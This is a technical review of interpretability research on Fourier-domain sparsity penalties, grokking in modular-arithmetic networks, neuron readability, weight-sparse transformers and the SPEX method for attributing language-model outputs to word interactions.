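After the networks generalised, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the energy in the transformer's embedding, but only about 75 per cent in the embeddings of two fully connected networks. These figures come from one run each, and one of the transformer's five "frequencies" was the constant term. The results suggest that a network can generalise on this task with a moderately sparse embedding.

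Much of the delay seems to come from learning a suitable embedding. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) gave fully connected networks different ready-made embeddings for addition modulo 113. Test accuracy rose late and suddenly when each number had its own coordinate or was represented by a vector from an OpenAI text model, but it improved steadily from early on with a Fourier embedding. Writing the numbers in binary also removed the sudden jump for addition, but not for multiplication.

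### An L1 penalty on the embedding layers

Weight decay removes surplus frequencies only indirectly. On the embedding alone, it penalises only the total energy of the spectrum, regardless of how that energy is spread across frequencies. The preference for a few frequencies must come from how the embedding interacts with the other layers.

Dalal and colleagues add an L1 penalty to directly favor sparsity in the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding matrices. They introduced it "to bypass grokking" and report training modular arithmetic models up to three times faster.

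"Up to" refers to the best case, so the typical gain may be smaller. A factor of three is not far outside the variation between identical runs in other experiments. In Manir and Rupa's comparison of architectures, the delays of five transformers with a weight decay of 1 ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps. The delays ranged from 20,000 to 64,000 steps on multiplication with a weight decay of 5. Measuring a threefold speed-up reliably therefore requires several runs with the penalty and several without it.

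The result is still plausible because the penalty acts on the part of the network that seems to cause much of the delay. But it depends on knowing in advance that sines and cosines suit the task, which Dalal and colleagues could learn from earlier studies of trained networks.

### Penalising everything outside the top five frequencies

Hongchao Zhang's project page, *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, reports a larger speed-up. The network is again a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings, trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, but it adds modulo 59. Without a penalty, it took about 55,000 epochs to generalise. It then depended on the roughly ten internal directions that carry the main frequencies, since removing them lowered its accuracy by 97.3 per cent.

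Hongchao Zhang then trained new networks with a penalty added to the cross-entropy, equal to λ times the embedding's energy outside its five strongest frequencies. The table gives the epoch at which each network generalised. The networks in the last column began training on examples chosen for their relevance to the task.

| λ | Ordinary training | Relevant examples first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stalled | 12,559 |
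| 0.01 | 9,361 | 12,811 |
| 0.1 | 5,290 | 11,027 |
| 1 | 2,156 | 15,546 |
| 10 | 1,416 | 10,059 |

The 39-fold speed-up reported on the page for the best result is 55,000 divided by 1,416. The unpenalised run in the table had not generalised by epoch 55,000, so 55,000 is a cut-off rather than the time that run took to generalise.

Each setting was run only once, but with ordinary training, every increase in λ reduced the time. The run with λ = 10 finished 6.6 times sooner than the one with λ = 0.01, well beyond the 2.5-fold difference between Manir and Rupa's identical transformers. The penalty therefore very probably speeds up training on this task, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The last column shows no such trend, and λ = 1 gave the slowest run there. Hongchao Zhang attributes this to a conflict between the penalty and restricting the data early in training.

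Unlike an L1 penalty, this penalty acts only on frequencies outside the top five. Suppose an embedding has five frequencies of amplitude 1 and ten of amplitude 0.1. An L1 penalty on the amplitudes equals 6, of which 5 comes from the frequencies worth keeping, and it shrinks all 15 at the same rate. The energy outside the top five is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, all of it from the surplus frequencies, so the top-five penalty doesn't shrink the five strongest, much like the k-term function in EN-S. However, someone has to choose the number five in advance, whereas with an L1 penalty, λ and the data determine how many frequencies survive. The top-five penalty also shrinks the surplus frequencies more weakly as they get smaller, because it squares their amplitudes.

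Fixing the five strongest frequencies early does little harm in addition modulo a prime, because no single frequency is better than another and most sets of five separate the answers reasonably well. In a task where only certain frequencies are useful, the strongest ones at the start could be the wrong ones.

Hongchao Zhang also tried penalties that do not specify a basis. One lowered the spectral entropy of the embedding, which concentrates it in a few directions. Training on addition stalled because the embedding collapsed to a single direction, and even one frequency needs two, for its cosine and its sine. Training also stalled with another penalty, which kept the embedding's five strongest directions.

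According to the page, the second result shows that the right number of dimensions is not enough without the right basis, but the comparison is not fully matched. Five frequencies need up to ten directions, so the network restricted to five directions had room for only two complete frequencies. A version with ten freely chosen directions would separate the effect of the basis from that of the number of dimensions.

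On two tasks without a delay, finding the larger of two numbers and deciding whether a is greater than b, the Fourier penalty made almost no difference. The networks generalised after 52 and 60 epochs with it, and 50 and 57 without it.

### An L1 penalty on the ordinary weights

By contrast, when Nanda and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the weights themselves in 2023, no run generalised. They replaced weight decay with λ times the sum of the absolute weights, using λ = 1, 10 and 100 and three random starting points. When they instead replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, all three runs generalised at dropout rates of both 0.2 and 0.5.

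They suggest that the L1 penalty makes the weights sparse in the wrong basis. Each column of the embedding has one entry for each of the 113 numbers. If a column is scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, the absolute values of its entries add up to 1 for a spike, which has a single non-zero entry, and to about 9.6 for a cosine, which has almost no zero entries. The absolute values of the Fourier coefficients, scaled in the same way, add up to 10.6 for the spike and 1.4 for the cosine. An L1 penalty on the entries therefore favours columns that single out individual numbers, which suits memorisation, while one on the Fourier coefficients favours the waves that the rotation algorithm uses.

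A later experiment limits this conclusion. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a small fully connected network to add modulo 97 on 40 per cent of the pairs, with an L1 penalty on its ordinary weights. The network memorised the training pairs first and generalised later, as networks do with weight decay. Smaller penalties and lower learning rates lengthened the delay.

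Notsawo and colleagues also give a theorem for this behaviour. If the penalty is small, training first fits the data while the parameters stay near their starting values. The penalty then gradually moves the network towards the solution it favours, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). If that solution generalises, the result is grokking. If the penalty is too large, the network may never fit the training data.

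The 2023 penalties may simply have been too strong. The transformer had more than 200,000 weights, so even with λ = 1, the sum of their absolute values could easily exceed the cross-entropy loss, which was only about 4.7 for random guessing. The two networks also differed in architecture. Together, the experiments show that an L1 penalty on ordinary weights can prevent generalisation but doesn't always do so. The calculation with the spike and the cosine shows why such a penalty is a poor match for the rotation algorithm, but not that a network trained with it must fail to generalise.

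The dropout runs also show that a network can predict well without a sparse embedding. Nanda and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies have the same size and close to 1 when one frequency dominates. The embeddings of one-layer transformers with weight decay and the same modulus scored between 0.62 and 0.80. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.26, but accuracy still exceeded 99.95 per cent. The logits of the dropout networks were still largely sums of cosines at five to seven key frequencies. Dropout probably favours redundant copies of the same information, since any unit may be missing at a given step.

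### Multiplication needs a different Fourier basis

Hongchao Zhang also applied the top-five penalty to multiplication modulo p, still using the ordinary Fourier basis. Training stalled with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not help, but the experiment does not show that it caused the failure. Lowering the spectral entropy, which had failed on addition, did lead to generalisation on multiplication, after 23,217 epochs. All ten networks that Manir and Rupa trained on multiplication in their comparison of architectures also generalised, with weight decay alone.

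Earlier work had suggested that networks multiply in a less orderly way than they add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a few dominant frequencies for addition, but components at all frequencies for multiplication. Embeddings from a network that had learned addition sped up learning subtraction, and vice versa, but neither helped with multiplication.

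*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the apparent disorder comes from the choice of basis. For example, the powers of 3 modulo the prime 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. Every non-zero number modulo 7 is therefore a power of 3, and its exponent is its discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
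| Wave of frequency 1 in the logarithm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Multiplying two numbers modulo 7 is equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo 6. For 5 × 6, the logarithms are 5 and 3, which sum to 8, or 2 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 2 is 2, which is also the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. A network can therefore multiply with the same rotation algorithm it uses for addition if its embedding consists of waves in the logarithm of a number instead of the number itself. These waves form the multiplicative Fourier basis. The last row of the table shows one of them, whose entries look irregular when the numbers are in their usual order.

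Such a wave is as spread out as possible in the ordinary basis. If one combines the cosine and sine into a complex wave, as in the discrete Fourier transform, a classical result on Gauss sums shows that every ordinary coefficient has size 1/√p except the constant, which is zero. For p = 113, the L1 norm of a single multiplicative wave is therefore 1 in its own basis and 112/√113, or about 10.5, in the ordinary one. For p = 59, the ordinary basis has 29 frequencies, and any five of them hold 17 per cent of the wave's energy. A penalty on energy outside the top five ordinary frequencies would act on the other 83 per cent, which the network needs for multiplication.

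Nguyen tested this explanation on a transformer trained to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113, with the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues' network. It memorised the training pairs by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The Gini coefficient of its embedding was 0.07 in the ordinary basis and 0.58 in the multiplicative one. The multiplicative frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. A wave of frequency 56 completes 56 turns over 112 steps, so it alternates between +1 and −1 and separates the squares modulo 113 from the non-squares.

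Nguyen found sparse multiplicative spectra with four to seven key frequencies for ten primes between 59 and 113. At p = 113, about 80 per cent of random starting points led to this mechanism. Nanda and colleagues tested whether their addition network depended on its frequencies by deleting them. Nguyen did not run this test for multiplication, so the causal evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Neither Nguyen nor Hongchao Zhang reports training a network on multiplication alone with a penalty in the multiplicative basis, which would be the direct counterpart of the successful experiment on addition.

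If the modulus is not prime, no single logarithm covers all the non-zero numbers. Modulo 10, the numbers 1, 3, 7 and 9 are powers of 3, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 are powers of 2, so each group has its own logarithm and its own waves. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen and colleagues (2026) study multiplication without a single group structure and describe the Fourier mechanisms in transformers as "stratified". A penalty for such a task would have to specify which basis to use for which numbers.

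### Two operations in one network

A network that both adds and multiplies needs two Fourier bases. Hongchao Zhang trained transformers on inputs containing two numbers and a symbol for the operation. The penalty favored embeddings concentrated in both the ordinary basis and the multiplicative one. The last two columns of the table give this concentration, which has a maximum of 1.

| Network | Addition accuracy | Multiplication accuracy | Ordinary basis | Multiplicative basis |
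|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no penalty | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| One layer, λ = 10 | 25.7% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Two layers, λ = 10 | 35% | 32% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Two layers, λ = 1 | 33% | 63% | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The penalty made the embeddings much more concentrated in both bases, but no network learned both operations fully within 200,000 epochs. Hongchao Zhang concludes that the embedding was suitable but the later layers could not switch between the two algorithms, and that a single transformer layer cannot hold both. A few failed runs don't establish such a limit, since a different training method or a wider layer might succeed.

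The concentration scores may also overstate how useful the embeddings were. The two shares of the embedding's energy add up to about 1.5, but they could not total more than 1 if the waves for addition were perpendicular to those for multiplication. The embedding may have contained patterns that count towards both scores, such as the constant, which belongs to both bases but cannot help with either operation because it is the same for every number. Alternatively, the two scores may have come from different coordinates, in which case this objection would not apply.

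Learning a second operation is difficult even without a Fourier penalty. Castellon and Biswas, in *Biregular Sparse Initialization Shifts the Rate and Shape of Compositional Escape*, report that a two-layer transformer trained on multiplication after learning addition typically stays near 43 per cent validation accuracy. When they started training with most connections removed in a regular pattern, 11 of 15 runs reached at least 95 per cent. The starting point can therefore determine whether a two-layer transformer gets stuck, so low accuracy in one run is weak evidence about what the architecture can compute.

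With two layers, reducing λ from 10 to 1 raised multiplication accuracy from 32 to 63 per cent and lowered addition accuracy by only two points. The embedding was slightly less concentrated in both bases. Hongchao Zhang attributes the difference to conflicting gradients under the stronger penalty. On addition alone, λ = 10 was the best value in the table. A penalty strength that works for one operation can therefore be too high when two operations share an embedding, unless each has its own coordinates, as in the grouped penalty of Dalal and colleagues.

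## Do individual neurons become easier to read?

The penalties described so far act on the input–output function, the embedding or the attributions, not directly on hidden neurons. Researchers hope they will also make the neurons simpler, but this isn't guaranteed, because a network can compute a simple function with complicated parts.

### A sparse function can have complicated neurons

The product x₁x₂ has a single Fourier term. A network can compute it with two ReLU units:

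x₁x₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

One unit is active only when both bits are +1, and the other only when both are −1. As functions of the input, they are ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂) and ½(1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂). Each has four terms, and the single-bit terms cancel when the units are added.

Cancellation can hide units of any complexity. If we add two identical units with opposite outgoing weights, their contributions to the output cancel, so a penalty on the input–output function stays the same.

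Weight decay would remove such a useless pair, but the problem also arises when every neuron does useful work. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe two very different networks for addition modulo p, both with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. One is a lookup table with two neurons for every pair of numbers (a, b). Write A = 1 if the first input is a, B = 1 if the second is b, and 0 otherwise. The two neurons contribute

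¼(A + B)² − ¼(A − B)² = AB

to the logit of the correct answer for that pair. This is 1 for the pair itself and 0 for every other pair. Each neuron's weight vectors have a single non-zero entry, so their Fourier spectra are completely flat. For p = 71 the table needs 10,082 neurons.

In the other network, every neuron uses a single frequency, and 280 neurons are enough for p = 71. Its wrong answers all have the same logit, and the correct answer's logit is higher by the same amount for every input pair. The same is true of the lookup table, so after rescaling, the two networks' outputs differ only by a constant, and any penalty on the non-constant Fourier coefficients of the input–output function is the same for both.

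A single lookup neuron can be easy to read even though its spectrum is flat. A neuron that responds if the first number is 3 or the second is 5 is easier to understand than one that computes a cosine. But a reader would have to go through thousands of such neurons, and none of them shows the rule for addition.

### When a penalty depends on the coordinates

A penalty on the embedding acts more directly on the units, since each coordinate of an embedding vector is a unit. Whether the penalty makes individual coordinates simpler depends on how it adds up the Fourier coefficients.

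The Fourier transform of the embedding is a table with one row for each wave and one column for each coordinate. Suppose there are two coordinates and one wave has the row (3, 4). The sum of the absolute entries is 7, and the length of the row is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If we rotate the coordinates so that the row becomes (5, 0), the length is still 5, but the sum falls to 5 because the wave now occupies one coordinate instead of two.

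Such a rotation does not have to change what the network computes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that if one layer rotates its output and the next layer applies the reverse rotation, the two cancel. The addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues has no normalisation layer, so one can rotate its embedding without changing any output if one also adjusts every matrix that reads from or writes to the same internal vectors.

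A penalty on row lengths therefore reduces the number of frequencies in the embedding but does not favor any particular way of dividing them among the coordinates. Neither does weight decay or Hongchao Zhang's penalty on the energy outside the top five frequencies, because both use sums of squares. Common measurements also ignore this division. Manir and Rupa found 98.5 per cent of a transformer's embedding energy in five frequencies, but they added up the energy across all coordinates, so the figure does not describe any single coordinate.

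The sum of absolute entries depends on the choice of coordinates, but it doesn't directly discourage two waves from sharing a coordinate. The table shows three ways to store two waves.

| Row of wave 1 | Row of wave 2 | Sum of absolute entries | Sum of row lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | 14 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 10 | 10 |

In the last arrangement, both waves use the first coordinate and the second coordinate is empty. The penalty is as low as when each wave has its own coordinate, so only the task loss can rule this arrangement out. The next layer receives the sum of the waves but may need them separately.

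The penalty's effect also depends on whether it treats the sine and cosine parts of each frequency separately. Suppose one coordinate holds 5 cos(wa) and another holds 5 sin(wa). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two shifted waves of the same frequency, which are just as easy to describe. A penalty on the separate sine and cosine coefficients rises from 10 to 14.1 under this rotation. A penalty on the total size of each frequency in each coordinate stays at 10 but still rises when a rotation mixes different frequencies, so it better matches the aim of having one frequency per unit.

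An L1 penalty doesn't always determine the coordinates. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) considers ReLU neurons that respond most strongly to evenly spaced directions on a circle. If the inputs cover the circle uniformly, rotating all the preferred directions by the same angle doesn't change an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations. With a finite number of equally spaced inputs, such as the numbers modulo p placed around the circle, the penalty does select particular angles.

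*Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) fixes the axes in another way, by training a network to do its task from the first coordinate alone, from the first two, and so on. This leaves only the sign of each coordinate undetermined, and the axes depend on the task. An axis that training reliably finds can still be hard for a person to interpret.

### Why hidden neurons differ from embedding coordinates

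A ReLU acts on each hidden neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' inputs generally changes the function in a way that the next layer can't undo. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages meaningful features to align with them. According to the paper, features often fail to align even then.

The coordinates of large language models fall between these cases. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared the coordinates of the small model Pythia-160M with those of other models. It also compared the coordinates of several models with brain activity recorded while people processed language. In essentially every comparison, the models' own coordinates matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible axes. A language model's coordinates are therefore not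 arbitrary, but reading them one by one would miss some of the structure.

### Most neurons follow one frequency without a Fourier penalty

In the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, 433 of the 512 ReLU neurons (84.6 per cent) had more than 85 per cent of their variance explained by a single frequency. A short formula described each neuron using sines and cosines of the inputs a and b at that frequency, with products of at most two of them. The neurons' outgoing weights matched their frequencies. For example, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14.

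When the researchers replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with these formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. When they kept only the parts of the formulas for the cosine and sine of w(a + b), the loss fell by 77 per cent. The formulas therefore capture what the neurons contribute to the answer, and the activity outside the cosine and sine parts slightly worsened the predictions.

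This network had weight decay but no Fourier penalty. Morwani and colleagues explain the pattern through the margin, the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer. A maximum-margin network makes the smallest gap over all inputs as large as possible for a given total size of its weights. Very weak penalties on weight size lead to such a network if training finds the best solution.

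For a neuron that squares its input, let û, v̂ and ŵ be the Fourier coefficients of its weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. Its average contribution to the gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones is proportional to

Σ_k û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k)

where k runs over the non-zero frequencies. Each term is a product of three coefficients, while the limit on weight size restricts the sum of their squares. Splitting the same energy equally between two frequencies lowers the best possible sum by a factor of √2, or about 29 per cent. The neuron therefore contributes most when it puts all its weight on one frequency. The lookup table has a much smaller margin. Even with its weights scaled as favourably as possible, its margin for p = 71 is about a sixth of the maximum.

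The theorem covers squared activations and a penalty based on the cube of each neuron's total weight size. Morwani and colleagues trained such a network with 500 neurons to add modulo 71, and the strongest frequency held almost all the energy of each neuron's embedding weights. In a ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, that share was around 0.9 for most neurons, so the prediction still held approximately.

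In a later experiment with an even cleaner result, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on all pairs modulo 23, again without a Fourier penalty, and each of its 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency.

Given these results, a Fourier penalty can do little to make the neurons of an addition network easier to read. Finding single-frequency neurons after training with a penalty would not show that the penalty produced them. A fair test would compare networks trained with and without the penalty, ideally on a task where ordinary networks have neurons that mix frequencies.

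### A readable neuron can still give a misleading answer

Knowing each neuron's frequency doesn't fully explain how the network adds. He and colleagues found that a neuron with frequency w and phase φ in its incoming weights has phase 2φ in its outgoing weights. With a squared activation, its contribution to the logit of answer c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

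The first term in the brackets peaks at the correct answer. The second term is twice as large and peaks at an answer that depends only on the neuron's phase. One neuron can therefore give a wrong answer the highest score even though we know exactly what it computes.

The unwanted terms cancel when many neurons have the same frequency and evenly spread phases, which He et al. compare to a majority vote. The factor in front of the brackets still causes an error. If the neurons cover every frequency equally, the logits have a peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct peak is at 8 and the false ones are at 6 and 10.

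Some of a neuron's activity has no effect on the final answer. A ReLU is the sum of a linear part, x/2, and a symmetric part, |x|/2, and the linear parts cancel across neurons. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with |x| or x² in the trained network, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When they replaced it with x, accuracy fell to 4.1 per cent, about chance. Someone studying a single neuron's response could not tell which part affected the answer.

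A network that uses only a few frequencies can also combine them in a single direction. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Rangamani, 2025) reports the same six frequencies in the embedding, hidden states and output layer of a network that adds modulo 113. The output layer had 12 important directions, which formed six pairs with one dominant frequency each. In the embedding, however, the strongest direction combined waves of frequencies 47 and 29.

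This mixing made experiments less precise. When Rangamani removed a frequency from the output layer, the remaining frequencies still gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. In earlier layers, removing one frequency also weakened others. But Rangamani found the directions with a singular value decomposition, which can mix two waves arbitrarily if they have nearly the same strength, so some of the apparent mixing may come from the method of analysis.

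### Separating addition from multiplication

A network that learns two operations has more ways to mix its representations. Dalal and colleagues found that networks trained on addition and subtraction use the same Fourier spectrum for both. Networks trained on addition and multiplication store the two spectra in the same embedding dimensions, which makes it harder to change one operation without affecting the other.

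A lack of space probably does not explain the overlap. The addition transformer's five frequencies need ten directions, and the four prominent frequencies of Nguyen's multiplication network need seven, because one has no sine part. A 128-coordinate embedding has room for all 17, but ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to keep them in separate coordinates.

Dalal and colleagues separated the spectra by applying an L1 Fourier penalty to groups of embedding dimensions. Such a penalty could work by using the ordinary Fourier basis for one group and the multiplicative basis for the other, so that each kind of wave would be penalized much less in its own group.

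This is the most direct evidence that a Fourier penalty can organise a network's units, but it concerns groups of coordinates rather than individual ones. A group can handle only addition while each coordinate in it mixes several frequencies. Researchers also have to know in advance that the network should have two groups and which basis suits each. Switching off one group and checking that only one operation fails would be a strong test of the separation.

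### Measuring the joint effects of neurons

Fourier analysis can also show which neurons jointly affect a network's output. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) records whether each neuron in a layer is on or off and treats an output of the network as a function of these bits. A large coefficient of degree one points to a single neuron, and one of higher degree points to a group with a joint effect.

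Most on/off patterns never occur in real data, so the method sets the function to zero on them, which creates misleading coefficients. In one example with five neurons, only four of the 32 patterns occur. Neurons 3 and 4 always equal the product of neurons 1 and 2, neuron 5 is always on, and the output equals neuron 3. Eight sets of neurons then have a coefficient of 1/8, including the set of all five, although neuron 3 alone is enough to predict the output.

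Activation Spectroscopy therefore searches for large coefficients but rejects a neuron if simpler combinations already in the set can replace it. Reing and colleagues tested it on a four-bit function hidden among 96 irrelevant random bits. With 1,000 samples per estimate, the method's error in measuring each bit's importance was 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the best standard attribution method that could run. With 50 samples, the errors were 0.19 and 0.25.

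They also studied a network that classifies handwritten digits. When they trained it with more dropout, the method found smaller sets of important neurons and more redundant copies of the same information. This suggests that how a network is trained can change how widely it spreads information across its neurons, even without a Fourier penalty.

The results for a language model were weaker. In a RoBERTa model that classifies emotions, the method found groups of up to four neurons in one layer. For 32.4 per cent of 6,400 sentences, changing at least one of these groups altered the classification. Changing a whole group gave a different result from changing single neurons in only 0.96 per cent of cases. For one sentence, changing neuron 700 altered the predicted emotion, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not.

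Such joint effects exist, but the experiment found few of them. It would be useful to compare the 32.4 per cent with the figure for random sets of the same size. The method also ignores how strongly each neuron is active. Reing and colleagues note that every on/off pattern in their experiments corresponded to a single activation vector, but this is likely in any layer with many neurons, because two inputs rarely produce exactly the same pattern.

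Activation Spectroscopy only analyses a trained network. One could turn it into a training penalty on the joint effects of neurons, which would favour neurons that act independently, but this would not guarantee that each neuron is easy to read. In a typical network, the contributions of the last hidden layer's neurons are already added together to form each logit, and a single one of those neurons can still respond to several unrelated things.

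### Making the weights sparse instead

A different approach limits the connections between units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The researchers also limited each layer's activations so that about one in four was non-zero.

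To test readability, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else frozen at its average activation. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single non-zero weight. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary model's.

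One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single one. An attention head later attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit, with seven nodes and four edges, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and compares the result with a threshold. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal. The full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a simple list with two brackets. Predicting new errors is much stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

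The researchers chose the circuits they examined by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The parts of the bracket circuit also had 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some nodes, but not all, had a single meaning across all the training data. For more complex tasks, the network still spread concepts over several nodes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

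Weight sparsity constrains individual neurons because rotating a sparse matrix usually makes its zeros nonzero. But it would work poorly for modular addition, for the same reason that an L1 penalty on the ordinary weights would. A Fourier penalty on the embedding avoids that problem but does not constrain the connections between later neurons. The two methods therefore rest on different guesses about which networks are easy to understand.

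### Is it a mistake to train for simplicity?

Some researchers object to making such guesses at all. A dialogue on the forum LessWrong, *why not just train for interpretability*, argues that the world has its own natural divisions and that a network trained on it will reflect them. Imposing a structure before discovering those divisions is like drawing a map of a city without looking at it. Even if the world is sparse in some sense, this doesn't show that an L1 norm is the right measure or which quantities should be sparse. A wrong guess produces a confusing network that gives little indication of how to improve the guess.

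According to a comment on the dialogue, a weak penalty leaves the network almost as messy as before, while a strong one removes the flexibility that makes neural networks work. The penalty can also move complexity somewhere it doesn't measure. A network with a clean embedding can still have tangled later layers, and the bracket circuit stores the depth of a list in the exact size of one activation, which a count of connections doesn't capture.

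One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models replied that an assumption can be useful without being exactly right. In the researcher's view, assuming sparse activations is crude but already brings researchers closer to meaningful features than ordinary neurons do, and sparse connections bring them closer still. The researcher also considers the 100- to 1,000-fold overhead pessimistic, because the team had done little to improve efficiency, and argues that a readable model would still be valuable for research even if it were far less capable than the best models.

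Modular addition supports part of each position. Researchers found the Fourier basis by examining ordinary trained networks and only then built it into a penalty, which is the order the dialogue recommends. The penalty made learning faster when it used the right basis, so simplicity and performance did not conflict. They would conflict on multiplication, where the ordinary Fourier basis is the wrong one.

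Real data may not offer such a clear basis. Another commenter spent months adjusting the activation function of a DNA language model to make its neurons readable. They had hoped for one neuron per known binding motif, but found groups of neurons that each responded to one position within a motif. These neurons were readable, but they did not match the units a biologist would have chosen.

### Nobody has rated the neurons

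No person or automated method rated individual neurons in the Fourier penalty experiments described so far. The evidence that a Fourier penalty makes neurons easier to read is therefore mainly indirect.

A direct test would train several networks with the penalty and several without it, then compare pairs with similar accuracy. People or a language model would describe each neuron briefly from some of its activations, then use the description to predict its activations on new inputs. Repeating the test on randomly rotated units, as a control, would show whether the neurons themselves had become easier to describe or whether any direction in the layer would have been just as easy.

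## Can the sparse description be extracted after training instead?

A Fourier penalty acts during training and can raise the task loss. Researchers can instead train a network without the penalty and fit a sparse Fourier approximation to it afterwards, which leaves its predictions unchanged. For a function of 13 bits, evaluating all 8,192 possible inputs gives the exact spectrum. A language model that reads hundreds of words has far too many possible inputs to evaluate, so researchers study how its output changes when they remove parts of a single input.

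### Masking one input

Each masked version of an n-word film review can be described by n bits, where xᵢ is +1 if word i stays and −1 if a neutral token replaces it. The model's output, such as its logit for "positive", is then a function of these bits and has a Walsh–Hadamard spectrum. If the model writes text, the output can be the log-probability it gives to its original answer when it reads the masked review.

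*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." Suppose the score is +1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −1 when only one is present. The score is then x₁x₂, a single interaction. Both single-word coefficients are zero, so a method that fits one weight per word gives both words zero weight.

The procedure has four steps:

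1. Choose a set of masks.
2. Run the model on each masked input and record the output.
3. Find the few large Fourier coefficients that reproduce these outputs.
4. Compare the approximation with the model on fresh random masks.

Researchers call the R² from the last step faithfulness. It measures how well the approximation agrees with the model, not with the truth, so an approximation of a bad model can be perfectly faithful.

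### SPEX on language models

SPEX finds the coefficients with a modified version of the peeling decoder in EN-S. Kang and colleagues report that the original decoder failed on all their problems. Their main change is to the offsets, the flips that reveal which inputs a coefficient involves. Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 offsets for 1,000 words. Important interactions rarely involve more than five words, so SPEX takes its offsets from an error-correcting code and needs only 55. With three groupings of 256 buckets each, and one unshifted sample added to the 55 offsets, explaining one text takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls.

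The experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions from the HotpotQA and DROP datasets. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 fresh masks per input. The linear baseline fits one weight per word or sentence. The last column gives the best result from methods that enumerate all interactions up to a fixed degree, where those methods could run.

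| Task and input size | Calls per input | Terms found | SPEX | Linear | All interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 22,000 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 22,000–28,000 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
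| DROP, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |

SPEX beat the linear baseline in every group of inputs. Its advantage over full enumeration is that it can handle long inputs. It scored 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but for reviews of up to 14 words its budget exceeds the number of possible masks. On the question-answering tasks, it usually left a third to a half of the variance unexplained. These models may be only roughly sparse, or the decoder may have missed some terms.

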